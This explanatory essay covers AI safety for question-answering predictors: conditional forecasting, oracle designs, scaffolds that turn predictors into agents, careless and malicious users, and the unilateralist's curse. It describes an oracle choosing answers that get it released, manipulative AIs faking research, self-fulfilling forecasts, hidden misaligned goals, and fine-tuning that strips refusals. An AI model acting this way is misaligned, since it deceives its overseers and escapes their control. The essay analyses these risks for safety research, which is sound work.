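# Preventing misuse of very capable question-answering predictors by less careful actors

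## What a question-answering predictor is and how others come to use one

A predictor is an AI system trained to estimate how likely something is, or what comes next, given the information it receives. Weather models, for example, estimate the chance of rain. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, start out as predictors of text. Their developers train them on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and doing this well requires a fair amount of knowledge about the world. AI safety researchers have long been interested in predictors because a system that only answers questions seems easier to control than one that acts.

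The people who build a very strong predictor may know which questions are dangerous and how to check the answers. Building the system takes a large organisation and a great deal of money, but asking it a question costs a few dollars and requires no understanding of how it works. So customers, rivals, governments or thieves may use the same system, a copy or an equally strong one with much less care. A less careful actor here means a person, company or state that uses a strong system with fewer precautions than its most cautious developer takes, whether through neglect or intent.

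### Predictions and conditionals

Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the 8:05 train will be late, and it was late on 20 of the last 100 working mornings. A decent predictor with no other information answers 20%. The commuter then adds that it is snowing. It snowed on ten of those mornings and the train was late on six of them, so the answer rises to 60%. The snow is the conditional, which is the situation the predictor has to assume when it answers. In symbols, P(late) = 0.2 and P(late | snow) = 0.6, where the bar means "given". The answer changed because the second question was about a smaller set of mornings, not because anyone retrained the predictor.

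A conditional need not cause the outcome being predicted. If the commuter reports that the platform is still crowded at 8:10, the chance of a late train rises to nearly 100%, but the platform is crowded because the train has not come. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of buried treasure: if someone discovers treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. A predictor reasons back from the conditional to the states of the world most likely to produce it, and then forward to an answer. What it infers depends on what it knows. If told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

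This matters as soon as anyone uses the answers to decide what to do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a political example: a bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, because an economy that was already bad helped them win. A voter can't learn from that whether a Democratic victory does harm. One remedy is to make many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of human forecasters but costs only somewhat more with a machine. At least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

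### From predictor to agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. The train predictor chooses nothing, and its answer is the same whether or not the commuter's job depends on it. But someone can easily make it part of an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that passes questions to a model and acts on its answers. Suppose the goal is to be at the office by nine.

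1. The program asks for the chance of arriving by nine given each available action (train, bus, taxi) and keeps the action with the highest chance.
2. It carries that action out, say by ordering the taxi.
3. It adds the result to the description of the situation (the taxi is stuck at a bridge) and asks again.

Let h be everything that has happened so far and G the goal. The scaffold picks the action a that maximises P(G | h, a), carries it out, observes the result o, and adds a and o to h. The predictor still only answers questions. The goal is part of the scaffold, so whoever writes the scaffold chooses the goal, however carefully the developer trained the predictor.

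The loop also inherits the problem with conditionals. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a planner that always takes the action whose predicted outcome contains the most happy humans. If the predictor forecasts only what cameras will show, the planner could easily choose an action after which people merely look happy on camera. Avoiding this would probably require access to the predictor's internal representation of the world, and their whole project assumes that nobody has solved the problem of getting that access. They therefore set direct planning aside and look for safer uses, but someone else with the same predictor could still use it to plan directly.

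People already carry out parts of the loop by hand. The forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer conditional forecasts, according to Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a future in which political consultants ask for a candidate's chance of winning if the campaign runs one advertisement or another. A person would still read the answer and decide whether to run the advertisement. Replacing the consultant with a program that has access to the campaign's advertising account would close the loop.

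### Why an answer-only system was thought safer

The older name for an AI that affects the world only by answering questions is "oracle". *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong forum, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea at length. It started from the premise that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Restricting an AI to answering questions limits what it can do even if its makers cannot be sure of its goals. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

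The safety risk comes from an oracle's answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle earns its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would eventually lead its keepers to release it. Any sufficiently intelligent oracle of this kind would give that answer. They offer two designs to prevent this.

In the "counterfactual" design, nobody reads the answer on a small, random fraction of occasions. On those occasions, an automatic system waits until the true answer is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all others, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone sees what it wrote. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which on average is highest when o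 equals the expected value of F. The oracle gains no reward by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a forecast changed the profit itself. One company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, but earned 7.8 when the network's forecast of 6 was published. The network's error went to zero on the hidden forecasts and stayed above zero on the published ones.

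The "low-bandwidth" design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that its keepers consider safe, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no.

Both designs need a disciplined user. With the counterfactual oracle, the user must sometimes go without an answer, and must not put the same question to a second oracle when that happens, since the first oracle's prediction might then account for people reading the second's answer. With the low-bandwidth oracle, a user who trusts only five-bit messages must not combine messages from two oracles into a ten-bit answer unless they can verify the first half before asking for the second. An impatient user will drop these rules. A company that wants a forecast every morning could start rewarding the system for the forecasts it reads, which would bring back the incentive to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke list the level of precaution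 people would take among the unknowns.

Oracle designs can limit what the machine does by itself, but no design limits what people do with it. Even if an oracle is honest and has no tendency to escape, a true answer to a dangerous question is just as useful to a reader who means harm. A narrow channel does not prevent the loop described above either. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one plan from a list of about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576), and a scaffold can ask twenty questions in seconds.

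### Careless and malicious users

A firm that connects a predictor to its advertising budget and never looks at the advertisements is careless, since it wants something ordinary but skips a check. A group that asks the same predictor how to start an epidemic is malicious because it wants to cause harm. A user can also be careless in wording a question, by asking for text whose most likely source is a dangerous AI. This worry underlies the 2023 argument of Hubinger and colleagues.

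Careless and malicious users respond to different measures. Careless users mostly leave the settings alone, so a guardrail (a check that withholds an answer or action judged too risky) helps them as long as it is on by default. Malicious users look for a way around it. Other users mean no harm but switch the guardrail off because it is slow or refuses too much, so a measure that relies on users leaving it on fails with them too.

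### Three ways to get hold of a predictor

Most users query the original model. The developer runs it on its own computers and customers send in questions, so the developer can see the questions, refuse some of them and close accounts. This is much cheaper than hiring human forecasters. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to answer Astral Codex Ten's test question, which was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of predictions, gave 5 to 10%. A team of superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and need weeks. The forecasting companies usually build a scaffold around a leading model that another company trained, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model's developer, the forecasting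 company and the user asking the questions are then separate parties, and any of them may be careless.

Others obtain a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which let them run and alter the model unmonitored. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can leak them, or the developer can release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The holder can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data and costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Hubinger and colleagues also count it among the ways to impose a conditional, so a person with the weights can steer a predictor by more means than a customer who only types questions. Once the weights are out, the original developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

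The slowest route is to build an equal system, which requires neither permission nor theft. What protects the leader here is only its head start, the time between its first having a capability and others' having it. Forecasting gives some idea of how short that can be. The forecasting platform Metaculus once estimated that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, as Astral Codex Ten reported, and by November 2026 Alexander put ordinary models about six months behind the specialised forecasters. A user who does nothing but wait half a year thus gets roughly what the specialists have now. (That is the head start of a scaffold. Training the underlying model from scratch is much harder to imitate.)

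### Forecasting systems in late 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty forecasting questions, open to people and machines. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

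Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and other comparisons look more like a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero; in the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bots also varied widely in skill. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so access to a leading model does not by itself make a system a good forecaster.

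Results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also suggest that the best AI systems are close to top human performance. On its index, answering 50% to every question scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best specialised AI systems reach 68.8 and a typical superforecaster 68.9. Harford adds that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the machines answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. De Neufville, a former sceptic who now works with Preseen, also thinks the machines are close to top human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

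It is uncertain whether AI forecasters will go far beyond the best human experts. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is chance. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian version of an Economist article on the machines' success, treats the existence of such a limit as the key question, which matching human experts does not settle. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the danger from AI political forecasters comes less from superhuman foresight than from their low price, since anyone could put hundreds of questions a day to something as good as the best human experts. Other fields need not have the same limit, and in protein folding machines passed people long ago.

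These scores are for ordinary questions, but the loop that turns a predictor into an agent uses conditional ones. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems still fell short of top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

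None of these systems is a pure predictor. Developers train the leading commercial models further to follow instructions and carry out long tasks with tools, and a forecasting scaffold then has them search the web and start helper agents. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether "predictor" was still the right description of a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. Very capable systems that only predict still exist only as proposals, such as Scientist AI. In late 2026, a less careful actor can rent an agent that also forecasts well, and for many purposes no longer needs to write the loop that turns a predictor into an agent.

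## A safe predictor asked careless questions: the argument of 2023

In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues consider a hypothetical language model that is far stronger than any of its day but still only predicts. Most of the paper explains how the model's builders could question it safely. In a section on deployment near the end, they discuss what happens when someone less careful questions it, which they count among the largest difficulties of the whole approach.

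### The careful question

Hubinger and colleagues' main example of a useful task is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. The user describes a situation in which human researchers have made progress, and the predictor writes what those researchers would most likely have published, rather than offering its own ideas. The result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction, since a real paper with that title would probably have said something similar. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote the opening of a report presenting a supposed solution.

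The predicted authors have to be human, and this gets harder to ensure as the user asks for better work. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022. Similarly, a predictor told that a full solution to alignment will appear within a year has to infer how that most likely came about. Human researchers might have made a sudden breakthrough, or a manipulative AI (one that shapes what people read or see to gain influence) might have written a false solution. If the breakthrough is improbable enough, the AI is the more likely author.

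This AI need exist only in the world that the predictor works out in order to answer, like the earthquake that explained Hubinger's move away from the Bay Area. But the predictor's output is real, and someone will read it and perhaps build what it describes. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen et al., 2022) suggests a motive. An AI that has taken over its own world could guess that people in other possible worlds will ask predictors about a thousand years of successful alignment research. It could fake that research with little effort, and if the readers then build an AI from its instructions, it gains influence in a world where it never existed. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds far-fetched, but they argue that solving alignment within a year by normal means is also very improbable, and the predictor has to weigh one improbable history against the other.

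Most of Hubinger and colleagues' advice is about keeping such an AI out of the answer. A careful user asks about the near future, before powerful AI is likely to exist, or adds an event that would have held AI back, such as a disaster that destroyed the chip factories or a nuclear war that left enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. The user first checks what probability the predictor gives that event, because it may assign almost no probability to a war that people consider fairly likely. The user also divides long projects into short pieces and doesn't feed one answer into the next question, since a year's worth of research that appears overnight is a stronger sign of AI than the same research after a year. Once the answers stop improving, the user stops asking for better work. Even with these precautions, Hubinger and colleagues expect the method to fail for any task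 that no conceivable group of people could do.

### Why others copy the model and not the care

Once a leading developer has shown that one type of predictor can transform the world, a rival has little reason to spend heavily on training something different. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think it should be quite easy to get other developers to use predictors in the first place. They welcome this because they consider predictors the safest known way to get very strong capabilities.

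The same reasoning does not extend to the questions, because a rival who wants to try a different conditional only has to write a different paragraph. Even for small models, training takes far more computing than answering a question. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, and each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a chip common in AI data centres. If one H100 needs ten seconds to answer a question, each training run used as much computing as about seven million answers.

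In one situation Hubinger and colleagues consider, several teams are competing. One team's careful work shows the others what is possible, and they will probably soon have equally good models. One of them, perhaps with exactly the same goals as the careful team, may then simply ask its model for the finished solution to alignment.

In the other situation, a single team has the only strong predictor in the world, so it has no rival. A member of the team asks it, out of curiosity, to predict their great-grandchildren, or checks the predicted stock prices for the year they plan to retire. Such questions are dangerous, even though they ask about ordinary events, because powerful AIs may well write much of what people read by then, and the predicted text could come from a manipulative AI. The team member has no reason to expect this and reads the answer as an ordinary forecast.

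The forecast in the stock question can also make itself true, because a predicted fall can cause a sell-off if people trade on it. When several forecasts would each come true if given, accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor that took its own influence into account would favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the worst case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". As a remedy, the paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game. It also notes that a forecast conditional on how people react to it no longer affects its own outcome.

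It is uncertain whether real models would behave like this. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on historical text has never influenced that text, so its training doesn't reward it for either considering or ignoring its own influence.

### What the leader would have to do

A leading developer achieves little by being careful if others will soon have the same model and question it carelessly. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the leader must be ready to use the predictor quickly and safely for something that changes the situation for everyone. Developers will also use predictors to build more powerful AI, which shortens the time available, and they may not need new research to do it. It might be enough to train a model to take actions whose predicted results a predicted human approves of, if developers ignore the problem that results can look good on camera without being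 good. By the time a predictor can produce a full solution to alignment, there may be very little time left to use it, so the leader needs to have plans ready beforehand.

The most obvious plan is to use the predictor to produce alignment research. Another is to get a warning by predicting what the world will look like after some new AI is released. A prediction of ruin is probably trustworthy and could persuade the developers to hold back, but a prediction that the world will look wonderful is not trustworthy, since the new AI might have arranged the appearances. A leader could also look for the arguments most likely to make other companies slow down, which is risky if the predictor is good at arguing for false statements. Or the leader could sell forecasts about unrelated technologies and spend the money on safety.

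Meanwhile, nobody in the organisation may ask a careless question. Preventing that takes work at many levels, from simple filters that block obviously unsafe inputs to planning around tests and deployment. A filter might catch the question about great-grandchildren because of its date, but only if someone had thought of such questions in advance. The paper calls all this "a pretty tall list of asks" but is still optimistic. It expects progress to be gradual, with early predictors doing modest jobs such as imitating one researcher on a long run of good days. With early models, there is also more room to ask about later years, because powerful AI is further off.

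Unusual actions taken on a predictor's recommendation create a problem for everybody. They become part of the record on which later predictions are based, where strange events are slight evidence of a hidden manipulative AI. That leaves careful users less room for the unusual conditionals they need. Hubinger and colleagues call this burning "the weirdness commons" and recommend a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects. A company that ran its business on odd machine-made plans would use up the same room without knowing it.

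### Malicious questions

Hubinger and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse separately, because careful questioning does not prevent it. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world in which a global war stopped the development of powerful AI, and might justify this as a way to keep others from getting them first. A terrorist group could ask about a world in which a pandemic stopped that development, and then try to build the virus.

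Both examples use the technique that the paper recommends to careful users. Conditioning on a war or a pandemic makes it less likely that an AI wrote the answer, which makes the answer more trustworthy. This works equally well for a person who wants the weapon, so a malicious user who has learned to question the predictor safely is more dangerous than a clumsy one.

The remedy is information security, which means preventing theft of the model and keeping quiet about what it can do. Once people know that a capability is achievable, another group is substantially more likely to build a model that has it. The leader would find this secrecy hard to maintain, because the plan also calls for it to do something transformative.

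### The chance of an unmanipulated answer

Lucassen and colleagues had put the danger of manipulated answers into a formula the year before. (Hubinger mentored that work, so it is not an independent check on the 2023 paper.) As Hubinger and colleagues summarise the model, a team with a predictor faces three risks:

- **Running out of time.** The team does too little, and another actor causes a catastrophe first.
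- **A manipulated answer.** The team asks for too much, and the predictor writes what a manipulative AI would write.
- **Other harm.** The team causes the catastrophe itself in some other way, for example because its predictor is secretly an agent.

A team can lower its risk of running out of time by asking for the results of ten uninterrupted years of research, but this raises the risk of manipulation. Even if less careful actors never use the team's model, they shorten the time available and so push a careful team towards riskier questions.

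Let n be the probability the predictor assigns, before anyone adds a conditional, to the imagined world containing no manipulative AI. Let c be the probability that the conditional comes about naturally in a world without one. Lucassen and colleagues assume that a manipulative AI knows what people will ask and can always make the conditional hold, so the conditional has probability 1 in a world with such an AI.

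Take 100,000 imagined worlds with n = 0.99. Then 99,000 are natural and 1,000 contain a manipulative AI. If c = 0.1, the conditional holds in 9,900 of the natural worlds and in all 1,000 manipulated ones. The chance that the answer comes from a natural world is 9,900 out of 10,900, or about 91%. If c = 0.001, it holds in only 99 natural worlds but still in all 1,000 manipulated ones, and the chance falls to 99 out of 1,099, or 9%. The general formula is

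P(unmanipulated answer) = nc / (nc + 1 − n).

There is an even chance that a manipulative AI is the source of the answer when c = (1 − n)/n, which is about 0.01 for n = 0.99. Below this value, which is the floor Hubinger and colleagues describe, a manipulative AI is the more likely source.

Lucassen and colleagues then compare asking with acting. A team with a plan that has chance c of working can try it in the real world, or it can ask what people would write in a world where the plan had worked, and copy the result. Asking is better if

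nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c.

Dividing by c and multiplying out gives n > nc + 1 − n, and therefore

c < 2 − 1/n.

When n is 0.5 the right-hand side is zero, so at that value or below it asking is never better than acting.

| n | Asking, c = 0.1 | Asking, c = 0.001 | Asking beats acting if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 9% | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.9% | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 13% | 0.15% | 0.33 |
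| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.1% (just under) | 0 |
| Acting, for comparison | 10% | 0.1% | |

Asking a predictor about a plan can work better than carrying it out, because the plan doesn't have to succeed in reality. For example, a predictor can describe what researchers would find after a nuclear war, even though nobody wants one and the survivors might never get to use their research. It is often a mistake to carry out part of a plan and ask about the rest. Suppose a plan has an easy step with a 90% chance of success and a hard step with a 10% chance, and n is 0.99. Asking about a world where both steps worked gives an unmanipulated answer 90% of the time. A team that carries out the easy step itself and asks only about the hard one succeeds 82% of the time. Adding a likely event to the conditional makes AI involvement only slightly more probable, whereas failing at that step in reality ruins the plan.

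The table implies that with n = 0.99 and c = 0.001, a team should ask even though 91% of the answers are manipulated, because the plan itself would work only once in a thousand tries. This follows only because Lucassen and colleagues count a manipulated answer and a failed plan as equally bad. That is defensible in their setting, since a team that fails to solve alignment in time loses everything anyway. But treating the two as equally bad makes no sense for the insider who wonders about stock prices, who would lose nothing by not asking and who exposes everyone to the same manipulated answer by asking.

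The formula also explains the problem with the insider's question. The question contains hardly any conditional, so c is close to 1 and the chance of an unmanipulated answer is about n. But n depends on the date. Lucassen and colleagues note that an AI could also arise during the predicted period, so predicting ten years ahead might be fine, but a manipulative AI would very probably arise within a thousand years. If a predictor gave a 30% chance that such an AI would exist by the time of the great-grandchildren, 30% of its answers about them would come from a world that contained one.

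### Newer training data

In 2022, Lucassen and colleagues thought that n was probably well above 0.5 and that most plans had a low chance of success, so asking was usually better. They made an exception for cases where developers were "forced to include modern enough training data" that n dropped below 0.5. A predictor has to infer from its data whether a manipulative AI could be at work. This is improbable if the data comes from a time when AI was weak. More recent data contains more text by AIs and more evidence that powerful ones exist or soon will, and uncertainty about what other laboratories have built may by itself make a hidden AI quite probable. Predictors need recent data to be as useful as possible, so making them more useful tends to lower n.

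No one seems to have measured n directly for any current model. The nearest evidence is about how a model predicts an AI will behave. Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI in their training data, then gave each one scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised it to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%.

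Training documents about AI therefore change what a model predicts an AI will do. But the bad examples had only a small effect, which disappeared on a set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The rate on those questions was 40% with or without the bad examples, and the good examples lowered it to 6%. These results also don't measure n directly, because n is about whether a manipulative AI is secretly present at all. If the effect carries over, a developer could raise n by adding documents about trustworthy AIs. Lucassen and colleagues had considered leaving out alarming data but feared that this would weaken the model. The documents added in the 2026 experiment lowered average performance on seven standard tests by at most four percentage points.

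Another remedy in the 2023 paper is to train only on old data, and such models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on no text from after 1913. The further past 1913 an event falls, the lower the probability the model tends to give a description of it, while a modern model shows little change across the years. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest models of this type, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1930.

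According to *Time Machine Experiments*, telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work. This counts against training a model on everything and having the user ask about the past. Training only on text from before the date works better, but old text is scarce, and a model whose data stops in 1913 can hardly help with AI alignment. Hubinger and colleagues had a more recent cutoff in mind and suggested collecting large datasets early, before AI text became common. A careful laboratory might accept a weaker model for the sake of safety, but its less careful competitors have no such reason to give up a decade of data.

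### If a manipulative AI cannot always comply

The formula depends on the assumption that a manipulative AI can satisfy any conditional with certainty. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this is "clearly not fully true" and that the error makes questions safer than the formula suggests. The correction is easy to add. Let s be the chance that a manipulative AI foresees the conditional, wants to satisfy it and manages to do so. The chance of an unmanipulated answer becomes

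nc / (nc + s(1 − n)).

With n = 0.99, c = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the chance rises from 9% to 50%. The break-even point also changes, and asking is now better than acting whenever c is below 1 − s(1 − n)/n. For n = 0.5 and s = 0.1, that means any c below 0.9. The rule that asking never helps once n falls to 0.5 therefore depends on setting s to 1. With s = 0.1, asking stops helping only when n falls to about 0.09.

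In the discussion below the 2022 post, a reader suggested a way for users to lower s themselves: prepare ten equally good conditionals and choose one at random, so that the AI could do no better than guess. The reply considered four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural chance of 1/8. If the user asks about one at random, the AI guesses correctly 1/4 of the time, twice the natural chance, so the evidence favours manipulation by two to one. If the user instead asks for a world in which any of the four happens, the ratio is still two to one, because the natural chance is 1/2 and the AI can always arrange it. In this example, choosing at random gains nothing over asking a less specific question. Both participants thought this was probably true in general, though nobody proved it.

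Manipulative AIs may still lack the foresight or the motive. That would help careful users most, because a less careful actor will tend to ask for something obvious, such as the full solution to a famous problem, and obvious requests are the easiest to foresee.

Two further assumptions probably make the danger look greater than it is. People may underestimate c, because the predictor can fill in harmless details that they did not think of. For example, excellent alignment research in the present could mean that the field started earlier in the imagined world. Lucassen and colleagues also treat a single manipulated answer as fatal, but a predictor of roughly human ability could only guess what a superintelligent manipulator would write, and its guess might be poor. Hubinger and colleagues reply that nobody should take advice from a human expert doing their best to imitate such an AI, and that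 hundreds of these experts could be a serious danger. This is a good reason not to trust the answer, but a much weaker reason to think that reading one would be fatal.

### Assistants are not pure predictors

The analysis is about a model that only predicts, but developers have taken a different approach. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues called it highly unsafe to have a predictor continue text as an AI, because nobody knows whether the predicted AI is safe. Every major chatbot continues text as an AI. If Hubinger and colleagues were right about the danger, the leading companies have made the least careful kind of question the ordinary one.

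*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes these products in similar terms. Training on text produces a predictor that can imitate many characters, and further training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. A small experiment in the article shows that half a sentence can bring out a different character. When the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal. The model had been given a conditional and predicted a misaligned AI, as the 2023 argument would suggest. But the AI it predicted was an easily recognised caricature, and the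 model then gave a harmless answer.

The 2023 analysis would apply directly to these assistants if further training only added a conditional. Marks and colleagues judge that view somewhat too strong for the evidence. One study they cite found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during further training, rather than reveal an ability they already had. They are unsure how complete their own account is, although they did not notice it becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training. The view that further training only adds a conditional is therefore at best an approximation for current assistants. The difference in cost between building a model and asking it something applies to assistants as well as to pure predictors.

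Hubinger reconsidered the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). The claim that training on prediction alone yields a predictor has held up through a large increase in scale, and Hubinger now puts the chance of a catastrophe from this stage of training at 1 to 5%, down from 5 to 10% in early 2024. Hubinger keeps a revised version of the worry about strong answers pointing to an AI author. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so further training favours simpler characters. Once a model is strong enough to imitate one well, training for high performance may select a superintelligent character that is misaligned and good at hiding it. The misaligned characters that researchers have found so far were easy to detect.

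Hubinger's largest worry, estimated at 20 to 25% in 2024, is training that rewards models for results in the world over long periods. At least one newer predictor design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), rules out rewards that would make a model prefer some future states of the world. But commercial developers have a strong incentive to use such rewards, because customers would pay for a model that can run a business for months, and training a model to make money over that long would reward it for gathering resources and influence.

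## Why risk grows with the number of actors: two mathematical models

A cautious developer can set rules for its own staff but not for everyone else who gets an equally strong system. The more of these actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do something dangerous. Two mathematical models from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, show different ways this can happen. In one, everybody means well but some people make mistakes, while in the other, teams see the danger correctly and accept it because they want to be first.

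### One mistaken optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who could each take the same step alone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists oppose publishing, but one of them mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

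All the actors in the model want what is best for everyone. Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each actor estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let p be the chance that a single actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one. That actor holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

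P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. A more harmful step needs more actors to reach the same risk. If V = −3, p is only 0.13%, and the risk is 0.7% with five actors but 74% with a thousand. Five is a plausible number of leading AI developers, but a thousand users would be very few for a commercial predictor.

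Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It arises even when actors are unbiased. Each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimists' errors rarely matter because one optimist is enough to take the step. An earlier working version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless the step is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

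The clearest historical case Bostrom and colleagues give is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. Publishing the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to asking a dangerous question. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and all of them kept it secret, until the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it in 1979. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

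The curse can also prevent good plans that need everyone's cooperation, such as a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. An agreement by all owners of strong predictors to avoid certain questions would have this weakness, since a single owner who overestimated the downsides of joining could block it.

### Shared mistakes

Real actors read the same research, and users of the same predictor may even ask it whether their plans are safe, so their errors will partly coincide. One way to model this is to split each error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is the actor's own. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses this method to simulate groups of AI advisers. Applied to the example with V = −1, it gives the following results:

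| Correlation of errors | At least one of five goes ahead | At least one of ten goes ahead | Majority of five in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that at least one actor takes the harmful step. If errors are fully correlated, ten actors are no more dangerous than one. But shared errors don't cancel out in a vote, so requiring a majority helps less as correlation rises, and everyone is more likely to be wrong together. In the simulation, fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong about once in twenty million cases if their errors are independent, and in about 1.5% of cases if the correlation is 0.5. If everyone took safety advice from the same predictor, there would probably be fewer lone mistakes and more unanimous ones.

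### How well-meaning actors can correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues think actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. The most obvious method is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This is sometimes impossible because sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step. Even when actors can share it, well-informed people can still disagree.

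An actor who can't consult the others can set a stricter threshold. Its decision makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, and in that case its estimate is probably too high. If the true values of possible steps follow the same bell curve as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With V = −1, four actors who use a threshold of zero have a 50% chance of taking the harmful step. A threshold of 1 cuts this to 9%, and a good step (V = +1) still happens 94% of the time.

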